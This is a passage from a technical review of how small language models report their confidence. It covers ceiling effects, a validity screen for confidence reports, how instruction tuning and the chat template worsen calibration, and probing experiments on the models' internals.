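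Google's Gemma 3 1B reports nearly constant confidence. Cacioli's *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) covers 33 models on up to 1,500 MMLU exam questions each. Gemma 3 1B stated exactly 100% confidence for 96% of the questions, but its overall accuracy was 38.8%, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.498). A model with that accuracy that always reported 100% would have an ECE of 0.61. In Shen's tests, Gemma3-12B was almost as poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its ECE was only about 0.07 on questions that it mostly got right.

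### Ceilings in confidence and ceilings in accuracy

A high ceiling rate limits how well confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones, but the limit depends on accuracy. Suppose all the answers at the ceiling have the same confidence, and a share $s$ of all answers has lower confidence. At best, every answer below the ceiling is wrong. A share $s/(1-p)$ of the wrong answers then ranks below all the right ones, and the remaining wrong answers tie with them. If $s$ is no larger than the error rate,

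$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s}{2(1-p)}.$$

If a model reports the highest possible confidence for 95% of its answers and is right 70% of the time, its AUROC can be at most 0.58. The maximum rises to 0.81 at 92% accuracy and to 1 at 95% accuracy, because then all the right answers could have the highest confidence and all the wrong ones could have less. Reporting the highest confidence this often is therefore a much worse sign in a model that makes many mistakes.

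When a model's accuracy is near 100%, high confidence is justified on average, and the overconfidence gap has to be small. But the test then contains too few wrong answers to show whether confidence drops when the model makes a mistake.

Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, calculated how many errors it takes to establish that a model is confident in nearly all of its mistakes. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the share of errors made confidently must exceed 90%. This takes at least 35 errors if the model is confident in every one, and 139 if it is confident in 95% of them. A model with 95% accuracy needs about 700 questions to produce 35 errors, while a model with 60% accuracy needs about 88.

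After each of 452 answers, a prompt asked Gemini 3.1 Pro whether to keep or withdraw the answer. It kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, which suggests blanket confidence, but with so few errors the interval for that share extends down to 80%. Ten of the 20 models in this test made fewer than 35 errors. Small models usually make enough errors on hard questions for a more precise estimate, but they may not on simple tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence.

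### Cacioli's study of seven small models

Cacioli's *Verbal Confidence Saturation* is the most direct test of ceiling effects in small models' confidence reports. Cacioli publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The study covered seven instruction-tuned models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Cacioli ran versions compressed to roughly 5 bits per parameter on a consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory.

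Each model answered 524 TriviaQA questions twice, once with each of two system prompts. One prompt asked for an answer followed by a percentage from 0 to 100. The other listed ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so repeating the test would give the same output.

Cacioli predicted that the ceiling rate for percentages would average more than 60%. It averaged 91.7%, with individual rates ranging from 72.4% to 96.8%. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B never stated a confidence below 50% in more than 500 readable replies. A readable percentage was missing from 18.8% of replies to correctly answered questions and 10.1% of replies to wrongly answered ones, so the readable replies were not a random sample. Counting the unreadable replies as ceiling responses would raise the average only to 92.7%.

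Some information remained in the percentages. AUROC ranged from 0.527 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.683 for Llama-3.1-8B, and question difficulty had a correlation of 0.50 with the seven models' average stated confidence. That average comes from the stated percentages, so at least some of the information survived in them, and averaging over seven models made it easier to see. Cacioli instead takes the correlation as evidence that the models have information that is lost when they state their confidence.

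Cacioli also tried to predict stated confidence from the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, but this explained almost none of the variation (median cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.06). This is weak evidence that the two signals are unrelated, because stated confidence was nearly constant and left little variation to explain. Finding out whether a model has a better internal signal of its own errors requires looking inside the network.

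### The validity screen, step by step

Cacioli also applied a validity screen, a set of rules for deciding whether each model's confidence reports were worth analysing. The idea comes from personality questionnaires. If a respondent answers "true" to every item, psychologists discard the questionnaire without interpreting the scores.

The screen first sorts answers into four groups. Confidence of 50% or more counts as high.

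| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | $a$ | $b$ |
| Low confidence | $c$ | $d$ |

It then applies these rules in order:

1. If the model uses fewer than three distinct values, or if more than 95% of its answers are on the same side of the 50% cut, its confidence is Invalid and the screen stops.
2. If any of the four groups contains fewer than five answers, there is too little data for a verdict.
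3. If at least 95% of the answers are on one side, the analyst records a warning.
4. The share of right answers with low confidence is $F_p = c/(a+c)$. If it is at least 0.50, and the lower end of its confidence interval exceeds 0.40, the verdict is Invalid.
5. The share of wrong answers with high confidence is $L = b/(b+d)$. If it is at least 0.95, and the lower end of its interval exceeds 0.90, the verdict is Invalid.
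6. The difference $F_p - (1 - L)$ is positive when the model doubts its right answers more often than its wrong ones. If it exceeds 0.05 and its interval excludes zero, the verdict is Invalid.
7. The analyst reports the correlation between confidence and correctness, which does not affect the verdict.

A model that crosses a threshold without meeting the condition on the interval is Indeterminate. A model that crosses none is Valid.

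Suppose a model gets 300 questions right and 200 wrong, and has high confidence in 297 of the right answers and 194 of the wrong ones. It therefore has high confidence in 98.2% of its answers, which is enough for a verdict of Invalid under the first rule. The later measures also indicate a poor signal: $L$ is 0.97, $F_p$ is 0.01 and their contrast is −0.02. With only two confidence levels, AUROC is one half minus half this contrast, or 0.51.

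All seven models were rated Invalid when they stated their confidence as percentages. Each failed the first rule, so the remaining rules did not affect the result.

### What the 50% cut discards

The screen treats 55% and 100% as the same confidence. A model could assign 60% to every wrong answer and either 90% or 99% to every right one. Its AUROC would be 1, and any threshold between 60% and 90% would separate the right answers from the wrong ones, but the screen would still label the model Invalid because all its confidences are above 50%.

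The first rule can also reject informative confidence reports when a model is highly accurate. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time and reports high confidence in every right answer and low confidence in every wrong one. Then 97% of its answers are on one side of the cut, so the verdict is again Invalid, even though the confidence reports identify every error.

Cacioli corrected the screen in November 2026. The new version drops the first rule, so a lopsided split leads only to a warning. It also requires evidence that confidence tracks correctness before rating a model Valid, because the old rules passed about half of simulated models that kept a random 80% of their answers. In the saturation study, $L$ ranges from 0.949 to 1, so at least one of the seven models falls just short of 0.95, the threshold now required to establish blanket confidence.

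Moving the cut changes most verdicts. On the MMLU data, 24 of the 33 models were Invalid with a cut at 50%, while 28 or 29 were Valid with a cut between 90% and 95%. A model can be Valid at a high cut even if its confidence barely separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Gemma 3 12B passed at 95%, although the AUROC of its original percentages was 0.505, which is close to chance. Cacioli now recommends choosing one cut in advance, preferably the threshold that the deployed system will use.

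Some older small models fail even with a higher cut. Cacioli reanalysed data from *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024), which tested 11 models on ten benchmarks. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat was Invalid on all ten with the cut at either 50% or 90%. It never used more than six distinct confidence values on a benchmark, and its AUROC averaged 0.501. The share of model and benchmark combinations that were Invalid at 90% also depended on the wording of the request, ranging from 19% to 60% across the 17 prompting methods.

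The saturation study supports its use of the screen by citing *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026). That study had 20 models, most of them large, decide whether to keep each answer and whether to bet on it. Mean AUROC was 0.624 for the 14 Valid models and 0.357 for the three Invalid ones, a difference of 2.81 standard deviations. DeepSeek-R1 lowered the Invalid average with a score of 0.031, while the other two Invalid models scored 0.522 and 0.518.

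DeepSeek-R1's score came from a data error. The model had declined to answer 71 of the 72 free-text questions, but the software recorded each refusal as an answer that the model had kept and bet on, and marked it wrong. Cacioli has withdrawn the result, and in the revised paper also calls the comparison close to circular, because the verdict and the AUROC used the same answers and the same keep-or-withdraw decisions.

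The validation therefore no longer supports the screen. This does not affect the ceiling rate of 91.7% or the AUROC values in the saturation study, which Cacioli calculated directly from the percentages. These figures are better evidence than the seven Invalid verdicts.

### A prompt about an answer that did not exist

Cacioli also predicted that at least two of the models that failed when reporting confidence as percentages would pass when using confidence classes instead. None did, and most of the models stopped answering the questions correctly.

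| Model | Readable replies | Accuracy in readable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 96.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.7% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.8% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.4% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13.5% | 25.4% |

The paper's abstract lists six models with accuracy below 5%, but its results show five. The other two gave so few readable replies that their accuracy is weak evidence of how they would perform on the full set of questions.

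The likely cause is the system prompt, which contained an instruction to classify confidence by "how likely the answer above is to be correct" and to give no reasoning or explanation. The system prompt comes before the question, so there was no answer above. A model that followed the instruction literally would output a confidence class and no answer, and the reply would be scored as wrong. This would explain how Gemma-2-9B gave a readable class 99.8% of the time and a correct answer 0.2% of the time.

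The same wording makes sense once a model has answered. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used it with four larger models. They showed each model the question and its own earlier answer in a separate prompt, then asked for a confidence class.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. Qwen2.5-7B rated its confidence in its answers to TriviaQA questions using nearly the same ten classes, with an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.65. Because of how the ratings were distributed, the researchers took their examples of low and high confidence for further experiments from the classes "Unlikely" and "Likely". So one of Cacioli's seven models did use the middle of the scale on questions from the same source, also with greedy decoding.

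The two experiments show that Cacioli's experiment was not a fair test of confidence classes, but they do not prove that the missing answer caused the collapse, because they differed in more than the position of the request. A better test would have each model answer first, then ask it for either a percentage or a class with the answer held fixed.

Cacioli limits the finding to minimal prompts and greedy decoding, and notes that all the questions were trivia and no model had more than 9 billion parameters. The result for Qwen2.5-7B suggests that the ceiling depends on the prompt as well as on the model.

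### A handful of round numbers

A confidence scale from 0 to 100 has 101 values, but models use few of them. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models, all larger than the small models in this report, on three question sets. The models used 15 to 28 distinct values, and the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's reports. Those values were also too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100% confidence in 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right.

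A model's confidence can be informative even if it uses only a few values. GPT-5.2 gave one of its three most common values for 85% of its answers, yet it had an AUROC of 0.88. Two values would be enough for perfect discrimination if a model used one for right answers and the other for wrong ones. Confidence is less informative when a model gives the same value to both right and wrong answers.

When a model reports only a few confidence values, there are also few possible thresholds for rejecting its answers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B for its confidence on the SST-2 sentiment task. The model used eight values, and more than half of its reports were exactly 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of its answers would leave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. Getting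 above 98% would require rejecting 39.7%, because there is no threshold between the two.

Having few distinct confidence values can distort comparisons between methods. An accuracy-rejection curve shows the accuracy of the remaining answers as a system rejects more of the uncertain ones, and researchers often summarise it by the area underneath. With few confidence values, the curve has only a few real points. Joining them with straight lines instead of steps counts performance at thresholds that do not exist. In the tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues, agreement among four sampled answers ranked first of five methods with straight lines (0.808) and last with steps (0.683).

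Users with access to token probabilities can recover intermediate values. Merdjanovska and colleagues replace each digit the model writes with an average of all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities:

$$c = \frac{1}{100}\left(\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(x_1 = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(x_2 = d)\right),$$

where $x_1$ is the tens digit and $x_2$ the units digit. Suppose the model writes 95, with a probability of 0.8 for the 9 and 0.2 for an 8 in its place, and a probability of 0.9 for the 5 and 0.1 for a 0. The weighted confidence is 92.5%. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is only an approximation.

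On SST-2, the method raised the number of distinct values from 8 to 630, and the share of answers a system had to reject to reach 98% accuracy fell from 39.7% to 28.1%. But across four classification tasks, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE barely changed. Most of the new values only divided the same ranking more finely. The model has 32 billion parameters, so the gain could be different for small models.

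Changing the scale may also help. Dai and Wang compared five scales on models including Llama-3-8B, one of Cacioli's seven. Its efficiency, a ratio that adjusts discrimination for how well the model does the task, was 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 20 and 0.71 on the usual scale from 0 to 100. The size of the gain is hard to interpret because their formulas derive both halves of the ratio from the same confidence values. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did not spread out the six larger models' reports, which stayed close to the top.

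### How to find a ceiling

A histogram of the raw confidence values, with right and wrong answers in different colours, shows whether a model's reports cluster at the top of the scale. Each value needs its own bar, because wide bins can hide the difference between 95% and 100%. An odd spike may come from the software instead of the model. The first version of Cacioli's 33-model study included 980 values of exactly 50% for GPT-oss-120B, which the parser had inserted whenever it could not find a number. Removing them raised the model's AUROC from 0.530 to 0.800.

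The number of distinct values and the share of answers at the most common value summarise the histogram of reported confidence. Both can look bad even when a model's confidence is informative, as with GPT-5.2, so they need to be reported alongside AUROC. They also show how much information is available to any later correction, because relabelling cannot separate answers that share the same confidence value.

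When most answers have the same top confidence, the AUROC can depend heavily on how software handles ties. Suppose 97% of right answers and 94% of wrong ones have 95% confidence, and the rest have 80%. If each right answer is paired with each wrong one, the right answer has higher confidence in 5.8% of pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2.8%, and the other 91.4% are ties. The correct AUROC, which counts each tie as half a success, is 0.515. Software that gave ties no credit would report 0.058, and software that counted them as full successes would report 0.972.

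Harder questions test whether a model's confidence falls with its accuracy. If a model always reports 95% confidence, a drop in accuracy from 92% to 40% raises its ECE by 0.52. A calibrated model's average confidence would fall by the same 52 points. Large models can fail this test too. *BAS* (2026) found that they had almost no calibration error on multiple-choice medical questions but were severely overconfident on some harder tasks. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues) found that the confidence of Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o responded less to difficulty than human confidence does.

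The easy and hard sets need separate AUROC scores. Suppose a model reports 95% for each of 100 easy questions and gets 90 right, then reports 80% for each of 100 hard ones and gets 40 right. Its AUROC is 0.5 on each set, but 0.77 when the two are combined. The combined score is higher because the model reports lower confidence on the hard set, where more of its answers are wrong, even though its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either set.

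## How instruction tuning and the chat format raise confidence

Most of the overconfident models described so far are instruction-tuned. Their base models usually have better calibrated token probabilities because the two versions were trained with different objectives.

### Why next-word prediction rewards honest probabilities

Developers train a base model to predict each next token in a large body of text. The penalty, called log loss or cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and 4.61 when it is 0.01.

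Suppose a sentence continues with "yes" in 70% of the training text and with "no" in the other 30%. If the model gives "yes" a probability of $q$, its average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q).$$

The slope of the expected log loss, $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q = 0.7$, where the loss is 0.61, compared with 0.69 at $q = 0.5$ and 1.39 at $q = 0.99$. A model that assigns 0.99 has slightly lower loss on the 70% of cases it gets right and much higher loss on the rest. Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

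*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to whole responses. It considers all the responses to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. The model gives these responses a total probability of $\hat{P}$, and their share of the training text is $P$. If we multiply their probabilities by a factor $s$ and rescale everything to sum to one, the slope of the loss at $s = 1$ is $\hat{P} - P$. If the model gives these responses 80% of its probability but they make up 70% of the text, an $s$ slightly below 1 lowers the loss, so training should push the two figures together. This is a weaker property than a low ECE because it concerns a single threshold. The argument also assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

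The argument also does not show that confident answers are true. Log loss matches probabilities to the training text, so a model can learn a common misconception with high confidence. The argument applies to token probabilities, not to the number a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. Calibration over the meanings of sampled answers needs a further argument.

### Reward models that favour high confidence

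Instruction tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example conversations using log loss. Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm such as PPO adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. At this stage, training discourages overclaiming only if it lowers the score.

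Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour responses that state high confidence. They took preferred and rejected responses and compared the rewards for two copies of each, one with a random high confidence score (7 to 10) appended and one with a random low score (0 to 3). An 8-billion-parameter reward model consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, even when people had rejected the response. So did Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model that can also serve as a reward model.

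They also showed that this bias affects the language model's stated confidence. They trained Llama3-8B twice on the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score, once with an ordinary reward model and once with a corrected one trained to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. When the model answered directly, the corrected reward model gave a lower ECE on all six question sets, including 0.121 instead of 0.222 on CommonsenseQA. With the ordinary reward model, AUROC was between 0.498 and 0.525 on every set, so stated confidence was almost useless for finding errors.

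This is the best-tested explanation for small models, but it does not account for all of their overconfidence. With standard PPO, whose prompts did not ask for confidence, Llama3-8B's ECE fell in nine of twelve combinations of question set and prompt, although the paper describes the general effect as worse calibration. On school maths problems with step-by-step reasoning, for example, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% and ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean stated confidence was 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after it, so most of the overconfidence was already present before PPO.

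### Preference training that concentrates probability

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly. Let $g$ be the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of the preferred response, and $h$ the same factor for the rejected one. The loss for the pair is

$$\ln\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{h}{g}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

with $\beta$ a positive constant. This loss keeps falling as $g$ grows relative to $h$. In the earlier example, the 30% of texts that said "no" stopped the probability of "yes" from rising too far. A pair with a single recorded preference has no such counterweight.

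Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, use the term "preference collapse" for cases where an aligned model assigns the preferred response a larger share of probability than the share of people who preferred it. They argue that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is right.

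Xiao and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B, Vicuna-7B, Olmo 2-7B and Mistral-7B. After preference training, the ECE of their token confidence was between 0.142 and 0.201 on a mix of general and medical questions. Further training with log loss on 3,000 questions with known answers reduced it to between 0.024 and 0.065. These results show that small models can be poorly calibrated after preference training and that log loss can repair this, but they do not establish preference collapse as the cause. Xiao and colleagues chose these models because they were poorly calibrated, and left out Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B partly because its calibration was decent.

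### Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues suggest that models become overconfident because developers try to maximise scores on benchmarks that reward guessing. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine, including MMLU-Pro, grade this way, and the tenth gives only partial credit for abstaining.

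Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is $p$ then expects

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only when $p > t$. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points.

Kalai and colleagues support this argument with a survey of benchmarks, but they did not train any small models to test it. The argument also explains guessing better than it explains inflated percentages, because the usual grading gives a guess the same score whether the model reports 30% or 99% confidence.

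### Six models before and after instruction tuning

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU. They ran the tuned versions both with and without the chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into user and assistant turns. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the answer letter.

| Model | Base ECE | Tuned ECE, no template | Tuned ECE, with template | Accuracy, base to tuned with template |
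|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% to 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% to 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% to 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% to 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% to 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% to 74.5% |

Every instruction-tuned model was more accurate but worse calibrated than its base version. On average, tuning added 0.131 to expected calibration error (ECE), and the chat template added another 0.027. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that tuning is the main cause of the miscalibration and the template makes it worse. This holds on average, but the template accounts for about half of the ECE increase in Llama 3.1 8B and almost none of it in Qwen3 4B.

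The paper describes these scores as covering all four options of each question, but the numbers fit scoring only the chosen option. A model that is right 58.1% of the time and always nearly certain would have an ECE and a Brier score of about 0.42, as Gemma 3 4B does. Scoring all four options would give about 0.21 for both. Gemma's token confidence was therefore close to 100% on almost every question, so the ceiling appears in its token probabilities as well as in the percentages it writes.

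The template may matter more when models answer in their own words. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. Llama-3-8B gave 18 such answers as a base model and, after tuning, 637 with the template and 108 without it. For Qwen3-8B, the counts were 92, 924 and 378. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the changed weights, but most of it disappeared without the template in these two models, as did about half of it in Mistral-7B.

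Tuned models were also worse calibrated than base models when asked for their confidence explicitly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues proposed each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked how confident the model was in it, using P(True), a percentage, or one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". For P(True), ECE averaged over the six models rose from 0.096 in the base versions to 0.288 in the tuned versions with the chat template. It rose from 0.393 to 0.608 for percentages and from 0.340 to 0.501 for phrases. The base models' percentages were already poorly calibrated, as expected if next-word prediction calibrates token probabilities but not the confidence figures a model writes.

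### The same answer as the model's own or the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They placed the same option either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had chosen it, or in the user's message. Across the six models, confidence was higher for the "own" answer by 15.8 percentage points with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with phrases. The results for the three small models were:

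| Model | Method | Extra confidence in own answer | ECE, own answer | ECE, user's answer | Brier score, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | P(True) | 13.4 points | 0.233 | 0.161 | 0.192 |
| | Percentage | 8.1 points | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.379 |
| | Phrase | 23.7 points | 0.441 | 0.206 | 0.155 |
| Qwen3 4B | P(True) | 16.4 points | 0.214 | 0.212 | 0.204 |
| | Percentage | 19.5 points | 0.654 | 0.461 | 0.376 |
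| | Phrase | 41.6 points | 0.545 | 0.134 | 0.060 |
| Gemma 3 4B | P(True) | 31.2 points | 0.655 | 0.403 | 0.399 |
| | Percentage | 12.1 points | 0.713 | 0.592 | 0.546 |
| | Phrase | 27.3 points | 0.548 | 0.280 | 0.250 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. Sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with users, would produce the opposite effect. The average difference was in the same direction on school maths problems, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options, and also in OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2.

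The experiment does not isolate ownership completely. The researchers inserted every option, so most of the "own" answers were ones the model would not have chosen. Two of the three methods also used different wording, with "your answer" in the assistant version and "the answer" in the user version.

Instruction tuning may raise confidence because its data contains few examples of an assistant doubting itself. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in five common instruction-tuning datasets and found that the median response contained none. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Tsui also placed identical errors in either the model's turn or the user's. On average, 14 open models reached the right answer 64.5% less often when the error was in their own turn. This experiment measured correction rather than stated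 confidence, but the pattern is similar.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest letting the model answer, then starting a new prompt that presents the answer as part of the user's message and asks for confidence. This requires no retraining or access to the weights. Averaged over the six models, it lowered ECE from 0.288 to 0.190 for P(True), from 0.608 to 0.429 for percentages and from 0.501 to 0.240 for phrases. Only the phrases were then better calibrated than in the base models.

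### Better discrimination or only lower confidence?

The correction can lower ECE without helping to find errors. Only a quarter of the options in this test are right, so almost any reduction in confidence improves the score. For example, if a model gave every option 90% confidence, cutting that to 60% would lower ECE from 0.65 to 0.35 without separating right options from wrong ones.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not report AUROC, but their Brier scores give a partial answer. In seven of the nine rows above, the corrected confidence still scored worse than 0.1875, the score from reporting 25% for every option. Only the phrases from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B scored better. A constant confidence cannot score below 0.1875 here, so these phrases must carry information about which options are right. They may have carried it before the correction too, because inflated confidence can still rank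 the options well.

A plot of individual answers from all six models offers some support for a real improvement in discrimination. One group of wrong answers had confidence near zero when presented as the user's, but up to 60% when presented as the model's own. Lowering confidence in those answers specifically would help separate right answers from wrong ones. In the rest of the plot, right and wrong answers overlap heavily.

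Studies of error correction do not settle the question either. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong arithmetic claims into a model's reasoning and asked it to check its work. Gemma-3-12B explicitly rejected the claim in 30% of 30 cases, and in 97% when a user message repeated it. For Phi-4-14B, the figures were 20% and 93%. Every claim in this test was wrong, so a model that had become more likely to reject any claim, right or wrong, would have done as well. The benefit may also be smaller for a model's own errors. When Tsui presented such errors as the user's, models caught only 4% to 11% of them.

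A direct test would compare AUROC under the two framings, using both right and wrong answers that the model chose itself. Until someone runs this test on small models, the correction is best treated as a way to lower inflated confidence.

### Which stage of training is responsible

Comparing a released base model with its instruction-tuned version shows the combined effect of everything the developer did in between. That can include supervised fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning and imitation of a larger model, often on unpublished data. The ECE figures for Llama, Qwen and Gemma therefore cannot show which stage worsened calibration. Zhao and colleagues, who traced inflated stated confidence to particular circuits in instruction-tuned models, also leave a comparison of training stages to future work.

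Huang and colleagues followed Llama-3.1-8B through Tulu 3, a training recipe with published intermediate models. The share of questions with a confident wrong answer rose from 0.28% in the base model to 1.16% after supervised fine-tuning, 2.79% after DPO and 3.83% after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Confident right answers also became more common, but more slowly, so the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from about 4% to about 13%. The upward trend is more reliable than the exact figures, because other tables in the paper give different counts for the same base model.

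Confident errors increased even during supervised fine-tuning, which uses log loss. This is probably because log loss fits the model's probabilities to whatever data it is trained on. Fine-tuning data typically shows one fluent answer per question, even for facts the model never learned, so the model learns to answer with certainty.

Further training on different data can reverse the effect. In *Know When You're Wrong*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct further on the tasks used for testing, including yes-or-no judgements of answers, using three methods on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning lowered average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, gave 0.135 and 0.809, and DPO gave 0.117 and 0.785. According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but both lowered ECE slightly, mainly because accuracy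 rose, and only DPO lowered AUROC. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence of how to repair calibration than of what first damaged it.

In reasoning models, the effect of post-training on confidence also depends on when it is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning left confidence poorly calibrated before the model started reasoning, but gave the most useful confidence signal once the reasoning was complete. Supervised fine-tuning gave a weaker signal at that point, because the model was similarly confident in right and wrong chains of reasoning.

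## What the model represents internally and what it reports

An overconfident model may have no information about which of its answers are wrong, in which case asking for its confidence differently won't help find them. Alternatively, the network may contain that information but lose it before the model writes a confidence score, and anyone with the weights could try to recover it. Studies of the internals of open-weight models offer some support for the second explanation, but several of the strongest experiments used models with more than 14 billion parameters.

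### What a probe shows

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations, which later layers take as input. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations. They run the model on questions with known answers, save the activations $h$ at one token and one layer, and mark each answer right or wrong. They then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

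$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

predicts the marks. The test has to use new questions, because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise the ones it was fitted to.

If a probe works on new questions, the activations contain information about correctness that a weighted sum can extract. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. This suggests that stated confidence leaves out some of this information, but the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on answers marked right or wrong that the model did not have. The probe may also have learned which kinds of question the model gets wrong, which is less useful than detecting individual mistakes.

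A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues could predict correctness and stated confidence from activations at many points in the prompt, including points where changing the activations had no effect on the model's stated confidence. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

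### Tracing high confidence in two 3-billion-parameter models

Zhao and colleagues used this approach to find the parts of a network that raise stated confidence. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU and two sets of short factual questions, PopQA and NQOpen. Each model answered a question and then, in a second turn, gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 99.

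Their method needs a measure of confidence that changes smoothly, which written numbers do not. They therefore used logits, the raw scores that a network gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Let $z_c$ be the logit of the first token of the number $c$, just before the model writes its confidence. The measure is

$$D = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in H} z_c - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in L} z_c,$$

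where $H$ contains 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99, and $L$ contains 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. A large $D$ means that the model is likely to write a high number. Changes in $D$ had a correlation of 0.82 with changes in written confidence for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

For every wrong answer, Zhao and colleagues then copied the conversation and replaced the model's answer with the true one. $D$ rose in some cases and barely moved in others. They searched only the cases where it fell sharply, meaning that the model was confident in its wrong answer and much less confident in the true one.

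The search covered the connections between two kinds of component: attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. The score for a connection from component $a$ to component $b$ is

$$\bigl(o_a^{\text{own}} - o_a^{\text{true}}\bigr) \cdot \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=0}^{4}\frac{\partial D}{\partial i_b}\bigg|_{x_k}.$$

The first factor is the difference in $a$'s output between the conversation with the model's own answer and the one with the true answer. The second is the sensitivity of $D$ to $b$'s input, averaged over five steps between the two conversations. A connection gets a high score if its signal changes when the answer changes and $D$ is sensitive to that signal.

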